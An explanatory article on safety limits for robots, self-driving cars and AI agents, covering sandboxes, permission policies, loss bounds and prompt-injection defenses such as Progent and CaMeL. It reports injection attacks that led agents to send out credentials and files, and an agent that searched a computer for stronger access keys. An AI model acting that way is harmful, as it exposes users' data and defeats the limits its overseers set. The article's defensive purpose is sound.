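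A different posture might provide a better safe state. In September 2026, Agility Robotics unveiled a humanoid designed to work close to people (Claims Journal, *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*, 2026). It drops to its knees when a person comes round a corner (Tangermann, *Scientists Create New Humanoid Robot That Flinches in Fear*, 2026). A kneeling robot has less far to fall. If it can also hold the pose without power, it has an ordinary safe state, though it still needs its balancing software to reach that pose. The stopping time would have to include the time it takes to kneel.

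### Standards for balancing robots

ISO is writing a safety standard for these machines, ISO 25785-1. The Serbian standards institute's page *ISO/WD 25785-1* listed it as a working draft in June 2025. By June 2026, ISO listed it as a committee draft under consultation. It still has to become a public draft and pass a vote. DIN, the German standards body, gives January 9, 2026 as the start of a project to adopt it as a European standard.

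The draft covers industrial robots with "actively controlled stability", which need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. Like the 2025 robot standard, it includes misuse that the manufacturer can reasonably foresee, and it applies only to workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access. ISO plans a second part on integrating these robots into applications. That part will matter because the danger of a fall depends on where people stand and what the robot is carrying.

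Other groups are working on the same gap. According to The Robot Report, an IEEE study group has called for measures of stability, test methods and standards for how a robot should respond to a fall. In August 2026, China's industry ministry published a draft plan for at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, including some on safety governance, according to Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026). The ministry also wants humanoids in regular use in representative settings by the end of 2026, with capacity to deploy them on the scale of 10,000 units. Many could therefore be at work before the standards are ready.

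### Why no car can guarantee safety alone

Standing still offers much less protection in traffic. A car that stops on a motorway can still be hit from behind, and a moving car can be hit from any side. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, give the example of a car surrounded by other cars. Nothing it does can ensure that none of them will hit it, and it can avoid such situations altogether only by staying in the parking lot.

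The three researchers worked at Mobileye, which develops driver-assistance and self-driving technology. They distinguish functional safety from nominal safety, meaning whether a car makes safe decisions when all its hardware and software work as intended. A car whose components never fail can still drive into people if its driving logic is bad.

It is also impractical to prove good driving by counting miles. The proposed target is one death per billion hours, a thousand times lower than the rate for human drivers, and testing it would take about 30 billion miles. A car that only just met this target would still have about a 37% chance of completing those miles without a death, so a clean record would not show that a car was safer than the target. The developer would also have to repeat the test after every change to the planning software.

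Instead, they proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of mathematical rules for driving. A car that follows RSS promises not to cause a crash as long as other road users behave within stated bounds. The idea comes from the legal duty of care, which requires people to take reasonable care when their actions could harm others. RSS turns it into five rules:

1. Never run into the vehicle ahead.
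2. Leave other drivers enough room when you change lanes.
3. Treat right of way as something others give you, not something you take.
4. Be careful where visibility is limited.
5. Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

This guarantee is weaker than the one a robot arm's envelope provides, because it limits what the car is responsible for. A pedestrian who steps out illegally may be hurt just as badly by a car that followed all five rules.

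### A safe following distance

The first rule requires a car to keep enough distance that it can stop even if the car in front brakes hard. The minimum gap is:

*d* = *ρv*r + ½*aρ*² + (*v*r + *aρ*)²/(2*b*r) − *v*f²/(2*b*f)

Here *v*r and *v*f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and *ρ* is the rear car's response time. During that time, the rear car might accelerate at up to *a*. It then brakes at *b*r or more, while the front car brakes at *b*f or less. If the result is negative, the minimum gap is zero.

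Suppose both cars are travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h), the response time is 0.5 seconds and *a* is 2 m/s². The rear car can brake at 4 m/s² and the front car at 8 m/s². The rear car travels 10.25 m while it responds, reaching 21 m/s, and then needs 21²/8 = 55.1 m to brake. The front car stops in 20²/16 = 25 m. The gap must be 10.25 + 55.1 − 25 = 40.4 m, or about two seconds of driving.

If the gap becomes too small, the rear car must make what Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues call a proper response. It may accelerate at no more than *a* during the response time, and must then brake at *b*r or harder until the gap is safe again. They prove by induction that a car that always does this never hits the car in front. The car starts with a safe gap, and whenever the gap becomes unsafe, the proper response either restores a safe gap or stops the car without a collision. The proof resembles the one for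 Thumm and Althoff's shield, in which the robot always has a verified way to stop.

*Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) describes a later, computer-checked proof that the following-distance rule prevents collisions. The proof uses KeYmaera X, a theorem prover for systems that combine software and physical movement. A car can also use the rule as a monitor, in the arrangement that *Formal Verification of Safety Architectures for Automated Driving* (2023) analyses. A complex controller normally drives the car, and a simple one takes over with the proper response whenever the gap is too small, so the safety proof doesn't have to cover the complex controller.

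The proofs hold only within the assumed bounds. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8, it stops in 5 m less, and the rear car hits it at about 6 m/s. If the front car brakes as expected but a wet road limits the rear car's braking to 3 m/s², the impact speed is 10.5 m/s, or 38 km/h. Like the walking speed in the robot formulas, these braking rates are assumptions that someone has to choose.

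A cautious designer could assume that the front car can stop instantly, which raises the gap in the example to 65.4 m. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues object that driving this defensively would prevent normal traffic flow. They want regulators to set reasonable values, so that every driver knows what they may assume about others. This would settle who is to blame after a crash, but a driver could still brake harder than the regulation assumes.

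### Unknown friction and brakes

The original proof assumes that the rear car brakes less strongly than the front car might. *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (Koopman, Osyk and Weast, 2019) corrects the formula to cover cases where this isn't true. Suppose the braking rates in the example are swapped, so that the rear car can brake at 8 m/s² and the front car at only 4 m/s². The original formula allows a gap of zero, because the rear car would stop well behind the front car's stopping point. But the rear car would first hit the front car, because it is still accelerating while the front car slows. It needs a gap of almost 1.9 m to avoid the collision.

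Their larger objection is that a car doesn't have the values the formula requires. Its own braking depends on the tires, the temperature of the brakes, the slope and the road surface under each wheel. It has even less information about the car in front, which may have better tires or brakes than usual. Conditions can also change during a stop, for example if only one of the two cars hits ice.

Koopman and colleagues calculated the gap needed between two cars travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h). If the rear car can brake at 0.6 g or more and the front car at no more than 1 g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, the gap is 40.5 m. If the rear car is on ice and may manage only 0.05 g, the gap has to be 695 m. A car that always kept the worst-case gap would be impractical on dry roads.

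One proposal is to divide driving conditions into many small regions, such as flat dry pavement or icy hills, each with its own limits on braking. Engineers can then prove a safe distance for each region and test it on a real road. While driving, the car estimates which region it is in from evidence such as the temperature, the map and recent rain. It could also try its brakes occasionally to check how well they work.

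The proposal doesn't remove the uncertainty, as its authors acknowledge, but moves it into the choice of region. A car that takes black ice for dry pavement would follow at 40.5 m when it needs 695 m, and the proof for dry pavement would be no help. Still, the approach makes clear which judgement the car's safety depends on. It also allows a cautious fallback when the evidence is unclear, which a single average value for friction would not. (Intel, which then owned Mobileye, funded the work, and one of its authors worked there.)

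### Road users who break the law

RSS also has to account for people who ignore traffic rules. *Formalizing Traffic Rules for Machine Interpretability* (2020) compared recorded driving with a formal version of German rules for dual carriageways and found that people violate them to varying degrees, so a car that assumed perfect obedience would often be wrong.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues answer this partly with the fifth rule. If another driver fails to respond properly, the car predicts what will happen if that driver continues the same way, and looks for a way to brake or swerve clear. It may brake or swerve only if doing so respects its duties to everyone else. The rule requires the car to try, but a safe way out may not exist.

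Matthias Althoff's group at the Technical University of Munich, which also developed the shield for robot arms, uses reachable sets instead. Koschi and Althoff (2020), in *Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules*, calculate these sets for road users from the limits imposed by physics and traffic law. The car may follow only a path that avoids these sets. The researchers call the resulting guarantee legal safety. As with RSS, the guarantee is only that the car won't cause a crash.

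The limits already allow for some rule-breaking, and they change when a road user violates them:

| Assumption | At first | After a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of a motor vehicle | Up to 1.2 times the speed limit | Measured multiple of the limit, plus 0.1 |
| Speed of a pedestrian | Up to 2 m/s | Measured speed, plus any margin |
| Reversing | Vehicles don't reverse | Dropped once a vehicle reverses faster than 1 m/s |
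| Right of way | Vehicles give way when they should | Dropped |
| Leaving the road | Vehicles stay on the road | Dropped |

For example, where the speed limit is 50 km/h, the system first assumes that a car may travel at up to 60 km/h. If it measures the car at 75 km/h, it raises the limit for that car to 80 km/h. Each change applies only to the road user who broke the rule. CommonRoad's *SPOT*, a page on the group's prediction software, explains that dropping an assumption enlarges the area that the road user might occupy and leaves less room for the self-driving car. The self-driving car then keeps farther away from a driver who has broken a rule, as a careful human driver would.

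This works well for someone who speeds or weaves for a while, but less well for a sudden first offence. A driver approaching a red light at a lawful speed may not break any assumption until they cross the stop line. At 14 m/s, they reach a point 10 m beyond the line in about 0.7 seconds, which gives a self-driving car crossing that point little time to react. A designer can switch off the right-of-way assumption from the start, but the self-driving car would have to be designed for every driver at every junction ignoring the lights.

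When a violation leaves the car unable to find a safe path, it can fall back on one it has already checked. *Using online verification to prevent autonomous vehicles from causing accidents*, also from Althoff's group, describes a safety layer that provides such fallbacks in critical situations. But a fallback path may no longer be safe once the assumptions used to verify it have changed. When a collision has become inevitable, Koschi and Althoff recommend switching to a mode that reduces the harm.

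### Testing the assumptions on real roads

In March 2019, Koschi and Althoff ran their predictions in a BMW on four 17 km drives near Munich. The authorities had not yet approved using the planned paths to steer the car, so the researchers planned them afterwards from the recordings. They found a safe path in all but a few situations. In one of the failures, the system had no information about right of way and predicted that an oncoming vehicle would cross the car's lane.

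The 2 m/s limit for pedestrians comes partly from ISO 13855, the standard that supplies the approach speeds for robots. Pedestrians exceeded it in 5.8% of detections, and the highest updated limit was 6.8 m/s, a fast run. Motor vehicles broke the speeding assumption in only 0.2% of detections, while cyclists appeared to leave the road in 31%. Measurement errors and incomplete maps caused most of the violations overall, so these figures don't measure how often road users actually broke the rules. But they show that a system has to cope with apparent violations all the time, and each one leaves it less room to drive.

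People the car cannot see are a further problem. Koschi and Althoff place imaginary road users at the edge of the car's view, moving at any speed the limits allow. *Don't double it* (2026) warns that such worst-case assumptions can make a car overcautious, cause deadlock in dense traffic and even create danger by making the car unpredictable. Koopman and colleagues similarly point out that traffic would never move if cars expected a child behind every parked car. They suggest that a car should slow down when the evidence calls for it, such as when a ball rolls into the street. This is sensible, but it gives less protection to a child who runs out without warning.

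Lower speed helps in both cases, whoever is at fault. Koopman and colleagues suggest that new self-driving vehicles could begin below 20 km/h in a wide range of conditions, because at those speeds they can stop quickly and collisions with pedestrians are less often fatal. With a response time of 0.5 seconds and braking at 4 m/s², a car needs about 31 m to stop from 50 km/h but less than 7 m from 20 km/h.

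## Setting hard limits on what an AI agent can do

Slowing a car down makes a crash less harmful, whoever caused it. An AI agent has no mass or speed to reduce, and most of the harm it can do is to data, money and accounts, so its designer has to limit other quantities. Such a limit is hard if software outside the model enforces it, regardless of what the model outputs or the user writes.

### What takes the place of force and distance

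Five quantities are the main candidates.

| What to limit | Who enforces it | What it bounds | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files and networks the agent can reach | The operating system, a virtual machine or a network proxy | Which data it can read, change or send | The permitted places offer no way out |
| Credentials it holds | The service that accepts them | What it can do in someone's name | It can't find stronger credentials |
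| Money it can spend | The bank or payment service | Direct financial loss | All spending goes through the limited account |
| Actions per hour | The service that receives the requests | How fast damage builds up | No single action is intolerable |
| Actions it can't undo | The database, file store or payment service | How much damage is permanent | Someone notices in time, and the backup survives |

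The files and networks an agent can reach are the closest counterpart to distance, because an agent can't damage a file it can't open. Credentials, such as passwords and access keys, are more like the tool in a robot's gripper, since they determine how much harm the agent can do once it reaches something. An agent can't use a read-only database credential to delete a table, for example. According to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, a company can deploy an agent with read-only access far more broadly than one that writes to the live database.

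The assumption about credentials fails quite easily. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that hit a login error and began searching the computer's settings for other access keys. Giving an agent a key with limited access does little good if it can find a more powerful one in a nearby file.

A spending limit on an AI agent is like a force limit on a robot, and a limit on actions per hour is like a speed limit. The service that carries out the action should normally enforce both, because a counter in the agent's own software would miss anything the agent did by another route. Even a bank's limit would miss debts the agent ran up elsewhere, such as server rental billed at the end of the month.

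Reversibility may be the most useful property for software, because many digital actions can be undone completely if someone has prepared for it. It has no close counterpart in robots, since a robot can't undo hitting someone.

Robot force limits come from experiments on volunteers. Nobody can run a similar experiment to measure how many deleted records a company can bear, so the owner of the data or money has to choose an acceptable loss.

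### Keeping commands inside a sandbox

A sandbox confines a program to a listed set of files and network connections. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes the one that Claude Code uses for shell commands, the text commands that operate a computer:

1. The user or an administrator sets which directories and internet domains the agent may use. By default, commands can read files but can write only inside the project's directory, and they have no network access.
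2. When the agent issues a command, the operating system runs it under these restrictions. They also cover every script or program that the command starts.
3. If the command tries to change a file outside the permitted directories, the operating system refuses.
4. Internet traffic can leave only through a proxy, an intermediary program that runs outside the sandbox and compares each destination with the list of permitted domains.
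5. If a command needs a domain that isn't on the list, the proxy asks the user.

The file and network restrictions depend on each other. Without the network restriction, an agent could read a secret key and send it away. Without the file restriction, it could change the files that keep it in the sandbox and so gain network access.

Anthropic reports that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84%. That figure mainly measures convenience, though fewer prompts may also help people read the ones that remain, given how far the testers' attention fell over a long session. It doesn't show how many attacks the sandbox stops. The last step also brings back a permission prompt, so the network limit depends on the user's answer.

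The restrictions work the same way whether a bad command comes from the user's carelessness, the model's mistake or a prompt injection. A prompt injection is text planted in material an agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. In February 2026, during an exercise at Anthropic, a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like a routine task but included a request to read the employee's cloud credentials and send them to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 attempts. The instructions came from the user, so checks based on the user's intentions had nothing unusual to detect. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and outgoing traffic could have stopped it.

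A limit on outgoing traffic can still let data out through an allowed destination. Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work, runs code in a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system and files. Outside researchers showed that a malicious file in the user's folder could get Claude to upload other files to an attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy that filters outgoing traffic allowed the upload because Cowork needs Anthropic's domain to function. Anthropic then added a second proxy that accepts only requests carrying the virtual machine's own access token.

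The company now treats permitting a domain as allowing the agent to do everything that can be done through it. A designer who permits a file-sharing site, for example, has to assume that the agent can share files with anyone there. The company's 2025 statement that sandboxing leaves even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated" was therefore too strong.

Keeping a credential out of the sandbox is safer than trying to stop the agent from sending it elsewhere. In the cloud version of Claude Code, the sandbox contains only a restricted credential for git, the system that stores successive versions of a project's code. When the agent saves its work, a proxy outside the sandbox checks that credential and confirms that the changes are going to the permitted branch, a separate line of versions. The proxy then attaches the real access token, which the agent never holds.

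### Granting only the permissions a task needs

A sandbox usually has the same limits for every task, so the limits have to be loose enough to allow all of them. The principle of least privilege is to give a program only the permissions its current job requires. This is hard to apply to an agent, because the job changes from one request to the next and the agent often learns which permissions it needs only while doing the work.

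Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, present a system that writes and enforces such permissions automatically. In their example, a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that has arrived by email. The list asks for a summary of recent emails, posted to the user on Slack, a workplace chat service. One of the recent emails contains a prompt injection that tells the agent to forward the inbox to an outsider. Progent handles the task as follows:

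1. A language model reads the user's request, before it has seen any outside material, and writes a policy, a list of permitted tool calls. At first the agent may only search for the to-do email.
2. Ordinary software compares every tool call with the policy, including details such as the recipient. Rules that forbid a call take priority over rules that allow it, and the software blocks any call that no rule covers.
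3. Once the list arrives, the language model proposes a new policy that also allows reading email, looking up the user's Slack name and posting on Slack.
4. A solver, a program that checks logical formulas, determines whether the new policy allows any call that the old one did not. Here it does, so the change needs approval.
5. When the agent learns the user's Slack name, the model proposes to allow posts to that name only. This removes permissions without adding any, so it takes effect automatically.
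6. The injected email may fool the model into proposing permission to send email. The solver detects the addition, and the approver can refuse it. The software then blocks the forwarding, and the agent carries on with the summary.

Let *A*(*P*) be the set of tool calls that policy *P* allows. A new policy *P*′ takes effect without approval only if:

*A*(*P*′) ⊆ *A*(*P*)

Between approvals, the set of allowed calls can only stay the same or shrink, which Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement. An update that removes ten permissions and adds one therefore still needs approval. As in Thumm and Althoff's shield for robot arms, an unpredictable component proposes actions and a simpler program decides whether to allow them.

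The researchers tested Progent on AgentDojo, a set of simulated banking, travel and office tasks with planted instructions, and on ASB, a similar benchmark with ten agent scenarios.

| Benchmark | Protection | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo | None | 39.9% |
| AgentDojo | First policy only, without updates | 2.5% |
| AgentDojo | Updates, approving every added permission | 1.0% |
| AgentDojo | Updates, with a careful person reviewing them | 0% |
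| ASB | None | 70.3% |
| ASB | Updates, approving every added permission | 3.9% |

The agents completed about as many of their legitimate tasks as before. Only 6% of policy updates on AgentDojo added permissions, so a person would see few requests for approval.

The 1.0% attack success rate is encouraging because the test simulated a user who approves everything. But monotonic confinement did not contribute to that result, since it restricts nothing when every addition is approved. The low rate shows that the language model usually wrote narrow policies, even when it had read malicious text. Attacks aimed at the updating process raised the success rate only slightly. In ASB, most of the remaining failures involved malicious tools with names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate ones.

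The 0% is less realistic because Shi and colleagues assumed a reviewer who would never allow unrestricted payments and would always reject a malicious address, whereas the testers in Anthropic's experiment approved most of the dangerous commands. People might do better with Progent because its requests are rarer, but nobody has tested that here. Most of the experiments also used GPT-4o, a model from 2024. Against an agent based on the newer Claude Sonnet 4, only 6.8% of attacks succeeded without Progent, and 0.5% with it.

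*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) points out that Progent's guarantees require correct and complete policies, and that people make mistakes when they write them by hand. Progent also assumes that the user's request is harmless. If the employee in Anthropic's exercise had pasted the same prompt into an agent protected by Progent, the first policy might well have allowed the agent to read and send the credentials.

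An attack can also succeed without exceeding the agent's permissions. The Progent evaluation left out two AgentDojo attacks that persuade a travel agent to choose a different, legitimate hotel. Progent can restrict the agent to booking hotels, but it can't determine which hotel the user would have preferred. It also doesn't cover attacks that only change what the agent writes to the user. Other defenses, such as information-flow control, address some of these gaps.

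### Calculating the worst loss

The light-curtain formula, *S* = *KT* + *C*, multiplies a speed by a stopping time and adds an allowance. A similar calculation gives the most an agent can lose.

Suppose an agent starts making bad payments. They continue until someone notices, which takes a time *T*n, and until that person has revoked the agent's access, which takes a further time *T*r. Throughout this period, the payment service allows losses of at most *R* per hour. Revoking access prevents new payments but may not recall commitments that the agent has already made, such as scheduled transfers. If these come to at most *C*, the worst loss is:

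*L* = *R*(*T*n + *T*r) + *C*

If the agent can make 20 payments an hour of at most $50 each, *R* is $1,000 per hour. If it takes six hours to notice the problem and half an hour to revoke access, the agent can lose up to $1,000 × 6.5 = $6,500 in that time, however carelessly the user approves payments. If the bank will still carry out ten scheduled payments of $50, *C* is $500 and the worst loss is $7,000.

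The $6,500 figure holds if the service spaces payments evenly, one every three minutes. If it only limits payments per clock hour, an agent can make 20 just before the hour and 20 just after. Six and a half hours can include parts of eight clock hours, for example from 12:50 to 7:20, so the agent could lose $8,000 before anyone cut it off. The designer should either enforce the spacing or add $1,500 to *C*.

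Noticing takes up most of the time in the example, and it still depends on people. If someone leaves the agent running at 6 p.m. on Friday and first looks at the account at 9 a.m. on Monday, *T*n is 63 hours and the same limits allow a loss of $63,500, plus *C*. A designer can easily foresee that someone will leave an agent unattended over a weekend, and so shouldn't assume that anyone will notice within six hours unless an alarm or a fixed check makes it likely.

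Some limits work even if nobody notices a problem. A credential that expires after four hours limits the loss to $4,000 plus *C*, if renewing it takes more than a habitual click. A prepaid account that holds $1,000 and can't be overdrawn limits the loss to $1,000, however long the agent runs. A cap like this is equivalent to building a robot arm too weak to injure anyone, and is usually the better choice where the job allows it.

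Revoking access can be slow as well. Companies can restrict Claude Code through managed settings, which an administrator deploys to every developer's computer. According to Anthropic's *Deploy managed settings*, the program checks for changes every hour if they come from Anthropic's servers and every 30 minutes if they come through the company's device-management system. An administrator who relied on the hourly check would have to allow $7,000 instead of $6,500. Canceling the agent's credential at the payment service would probably be faster. Cowork makes this easier by giving each session its own token, so revoking it doesn't lock out the user.

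Isolating an agent may make problems harder to notice. A company's security software can't monitor activity inside Cowork's virtual machine, so administrators have to retrieve records of what the agent did afterwards. A designer who uses a virtual machine to limit what an agent can reach may therefore have to allow a longer *T*n.

The sum also leaves out every harm that has no fixed dollar amount per action. A single message can reveal a whole customer list, and an hourly limit can't help once the message is sent. An agent can also insult a client by email, sign a contract in the company's name, or give bad advice that a user follows. The sum counts only the account owner's losses, not harm to other people. The limit also has to apply to the whole account rather than to each agent, because ten agents with the limits in the example could together lose $65,000.

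### Stopping halfway through a task

Revoking access works well for payments because each one is separate, but other tasks are dangerous to interrupt. Anthropic's internal records of agent misbehavior include attempts to run migrations on a production database, the live database customers depend on. A migration changes how a database is organized. If an agent is converting 100,000 customer records to a new format and someone stops it after 60,000, neither the old software nor the new software can read all the records, and the company is worse off than if the migration had finished or never started.

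The humanoid robot with one foot in the air had the same problem, and the solution is again to cut power only after the robot has stopped, as in a category 1 stop. For an agent, this would mean refusing new actions, letting the database complete or undo the current operation, and then revoking access. The stop also needs a deadline, because a faulty agent might never reach a good point to stop.

A designer can make interruption much less harmful by having the agent convert a copy of the database. A person or program tests the copy, and the system then switches to it in a single step. If the agent stops before the switch, the live database is unaffected. For smaller changes, many databases offer transactions, which group operations so that either all of them take effect or none do. The database itself undoes an unfinished transaction, so this works even if the agent has crashed or is following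 an attacker's instructions.

Where staging is impractical, a backup limits the damage to changes made since the last backup. The agent's credentials must not allow it to delete the backup, or one mistake could destroy both copies. Cowork offers a setting that lets the agent read and write files but not delete them. This helps, but an agent that can write could presumably still overwrite a file with useless content, so the system should also keep earlier versions. Claude Code's automatic mode allows edits inside the project without further checks, partly because developers can review them through version control. This is reasonable for work already stored there, but version control may not restore changes that nobody had saved to it.

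Delayed commitment holds an action for a fixed time before it takes effect, as a trash folder does with deleted files. If the payment service in the example holds each payment for *H* hours and lets the owner cancel it, the loss before revocation falls to:

*R* × max(0, *T*n + *T*r − *H*)

With a four-hour hold the loss is 1,000 × 2.5 = $2,500, and with a 24-hour hold the owner can cancel every payment. A hold is useless if the agent can shorten it, and it doesn't suit urgent work. It also has to last longer than people take to notice a problem, so holding emails for ten minutes won't help much if the user reads the outbox once a day.

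Software can also trigger the stop. In Claude Code's automatic mode, the session stops once the automatic check has refused three actions in a row or 20 in total. If no user is present, the program shuts down. This stops an agent that keeps trying to exceed its limits, even if nobody has noticed. But the stop could come in the middle of a migration, which makes staging more important.

### Telling a model to stop and being able to stop it

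In September 2026, Microsoft released a draft code of conduct for its AI models. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) reports that the code focuses on human control and is meant to guide model development from 2027. The code requires models to accept shutdown and to fail a task rather than work around the rules, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026). In October, according to The Next Web, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, argued that an authorized person should always be able to stop a model mid-task.

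The code gives the model a rule, which works only if training has made the model follow it. Nadella's requirement is for an enforced limit, such as a way to end the agent's process or cancel its credentials from outside. A company should want both. A cooperative model can help bring a half-finished task to a safe point and is less likely to look for gaps in its restrictions. The outside control is for when the model doesn't cooperate.

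Anthropic likewise writes that training and instructions shape what an agent tends to do, but not what it is able to do. In a prompt injection test, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts, but in 5% to 6% of cases when they could adapt their attack over 100 attempts. If an agent has no credential for the payment account, repeated attempts don't make it any more able to pay.

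### Who can switch the limits off

Disabling a machine's safeguard took minutes in the German study, but users can turn off a software limit in seconds, as many Claude Code users have done with its permission prompts. A limit that the user can remove is still useful against the model's mistakes, but claiming that the agent is safe whatever the user does requires a limit that someone else controls.

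Managed settings let an administrator set the agent's limits. They override the developer's own settings, except in a few cases where a stricter choice by the developer still applies. A sample policy in Anthropic's instructions stops the agent from reading two sets of secret files, disables the mode that bypasses permission prompts and ignores any permission rules developers have written. Progent similarly gives priority to an organization's policy, and neither the user nor the language model can allow a call that the policy forbids.

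An administrator can still leave gaps by accident. If a company delivers policies in more than one way, Claude Code by default applies most settings only from the highest-ranked source and doesn't warn about those it skips. Cowork sessions that run on Anthropic's machines can't read a policy stored on the user's computer. Some changes sent from Anthropic's servers don't take effect until the developer accepts them. The administrator needs to check which policy each product is applying, much as an integrator has to measure the force an installed robot exerts.

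Safety also depends on what a system does by default after a fault. As of May 2026, if Claude Code's sandbox couldn't start, the program showed a warning and ran commands without it, though Anthropic provided a setting that made it refuse instead. A robot cell with the same default would keep running after its light curtain failed, which the 1992 robot standard already prohibited. A company that relies on the sandbox should turn on the stricter setting.

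Another approach is to set a limit that nobody can make exceptions to during a session. In Claude Code, a program outside the sandbox decides whether to apply the restrictions to each command, so a tired user can click to let a command run without them. Anthropic designed the first version of Cowork without such a program, because most office workers can't judge whether a shell command is safe. The whole agent ran inside a virtual machine, so Cowork became unusable whenever the virtual machine failed to start. Anthropic then moved the agent's main program outside, but the code that the agent runs stayed in the virtual machine, where the limits on files and network access still apply.

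People who work alone have no administrator, but they can still place limits with a bank or another outside service, ideally one that takes a day to raise a spending limit. They can still change the limit, but the delay prevents them from removing it on impulse in the middle of a task.

The comparison with robots is weakest on the reliability of the limit itself. Engineers can calculate a failure rate for a pair of contactors because contacts weld by chance, whatever the robot is doing. The same calculation would mean little for a sandbox if the agent inside it is looking for faults, and capable models can find flaws in software boundaries. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (UK AI Security Institute, December 2026) reports that two OpenAI models, with their cyber safeguards disabled, compromised a hardened test network in every completed run.

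Anthropic's experience suggests that such faults are more likely in custom-built components than in standard ones. The standard components in its products, such as virtual machines and the isolation features of operating systems, have held up, while the parts it built itself have failed, including the proxy that let files out through a permitted domain. Designers can reduce the risk by using well-tested components and combining limits that different organizations enforce. For example, if an agent escapes from its sandbox but holds only the credential for a prepaid account, the bank still won't let it spend more than the balance.

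## Separating untrusted content from an agent's powers

An agent can't misuse a power it doesn't have, but many useful jobs need several powers that are dangerous in combination. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to summarize her recent emails about a project and send the summary to her manager. The agent has to read her mailbox and send mail, so a sandbox can't block either. One of the emails, from a stranger, contains an instruction to ignore the request and forward the top message in her mailbox to an outside address.

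She hasn't checked who wrote the emails, because she wanted the agent to save her from reading them. Hardly anyone would follow a rule that users must vet every message first, so the design has to protect her when she doesn't check.

### How a prompt injection works

The instruction in the stranger's email is a prompt injection. A language model receives the developer's instructions, the user's request and everything the agent has read as a single sequence of tokens (fragments of text). In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) compares prompt injection to SQL injection, an older attack that makes a database run someone's input as a command. He writes that nobody knows a reliable way to make a model follow the instructions in one part of the sequence while safely handling those in another. This injection is indirect because it arrives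 in material the agent reads, whereas a direct injection is part of the user's own input.

Developers can train models to resist injections, or can filter what the models read. This can make successful attacks rare. In a test that Anthropic commissioned in 2026, none of 720 attempts succeeded against three of its models. But an attacker can keep adapting. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to revise injections according to which ones worked, and found that tests with fixed injections often greatly overestimate how well a defense works. Defenses that restrict what the agent can do, whatever it reads, tended to withstand the adaptive attacks better.

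### Meta's Rule of Two

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a simple restriction of this kind. Until models can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

- It processes untrusted input.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change things or communicate with the outside world.

The email agent has all three, and Meta suggests several ways to remove one. The agent could read mail only from trusted senders, such as close friends, or work in a test environment without private data. It could also send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft. A fixed list of recipients suits the project summary task best. If the agent can write only to the manager, the stranger receives nothing, even if the model follows the injected instructions and the user never checks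 the draft.

When a job needs all three properties, Meta requires supervision, through human approval or "another reliable means of validation". But a human approver may not pay attention, as happened in Anthropic's experiment, and Meta lists a user "blindly confirming" a warning among the ways a compliant design can fail.

Some designs that officially have only two properties also rely on the approver. Meta's example travel assistant reads the web and holds the user's private data, and it complies with the rule partly by asking the user to confirm every reservation or payment. If the user confirms out of habit, the assistant in effect has all three properties. Protection that doesn't depend on the user would require a fixed limit instead.

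The rule is also coarse because it applies to a whole session. An agent can change which properties it has partway through, for example by browsing the web and then giving up outside communication before it opens internal systems. But the rule doesn't distinguish a payment amount the user typed from one that came from a stranger's email.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

*The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* (Willison, 2023) proposed dividing the agent between two models. A privileged model has the tools but never receives untrusted text, which goes to a quarantined model without tools. The privileged model can have the software display a summary by its label, "email-summary-1", without receiving the summary's text. An instruction in an email to delete the whole mailbox therefore reaches only the quarantined model, which can't delete anything.

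In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind pointed out that an injection in this design can't make the quarantined model use a tool, but can still change the model's answer, such as the address to which the agent will send a document. Their system, CaMeL, adds labels and policy checks to guard against this.

Willison illustrates CaMeL with a user who asks the agent to find Bob's address in her last email and send him a reminder about tomorrow's meeting:

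1. The planner, a model that sees the request and descriptions of the tools but no emails, writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The program fetches the last email, extracts Bob's address and sends the reminder there.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and attaches labels that record where the text came from and who may read it.
3. The quarantined model looks for Bob's address in the email. It has no tools, and its answer must have the format of an email address.
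4. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable, along with labels showing that it came from the email. The planner doesn't see it.
5. Before sending anything, the interpreter runs a policy, a small function that examines the tool, the values passed to it and their labels. Here the policy requires a trusted recipient. If the user's settings list the address as trusted, the reminder goes out. Otherwise the system can ask the user to approve it.

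Suppose the email also tells the agent to forward the whole inbox to a stranger. The program has no step that forwards the inbox, and nothing in the email can add one. A subtler injection might say that Bob has a new address and give the stranger's. The quarantined model may return that address, but the policy check stops the reminder or requires the user's approval. It would do the same if Bob really had changed his address, because the check doesn't depend on whether the email is true.

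### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) describes CaMeL's guarantee as control-flow integrity, which means that the choice and order of tool calls stay within a plan that depends only on the user's request and other trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the plan runs, but can't add a branch. The policies separately restrict which data can go into each call.

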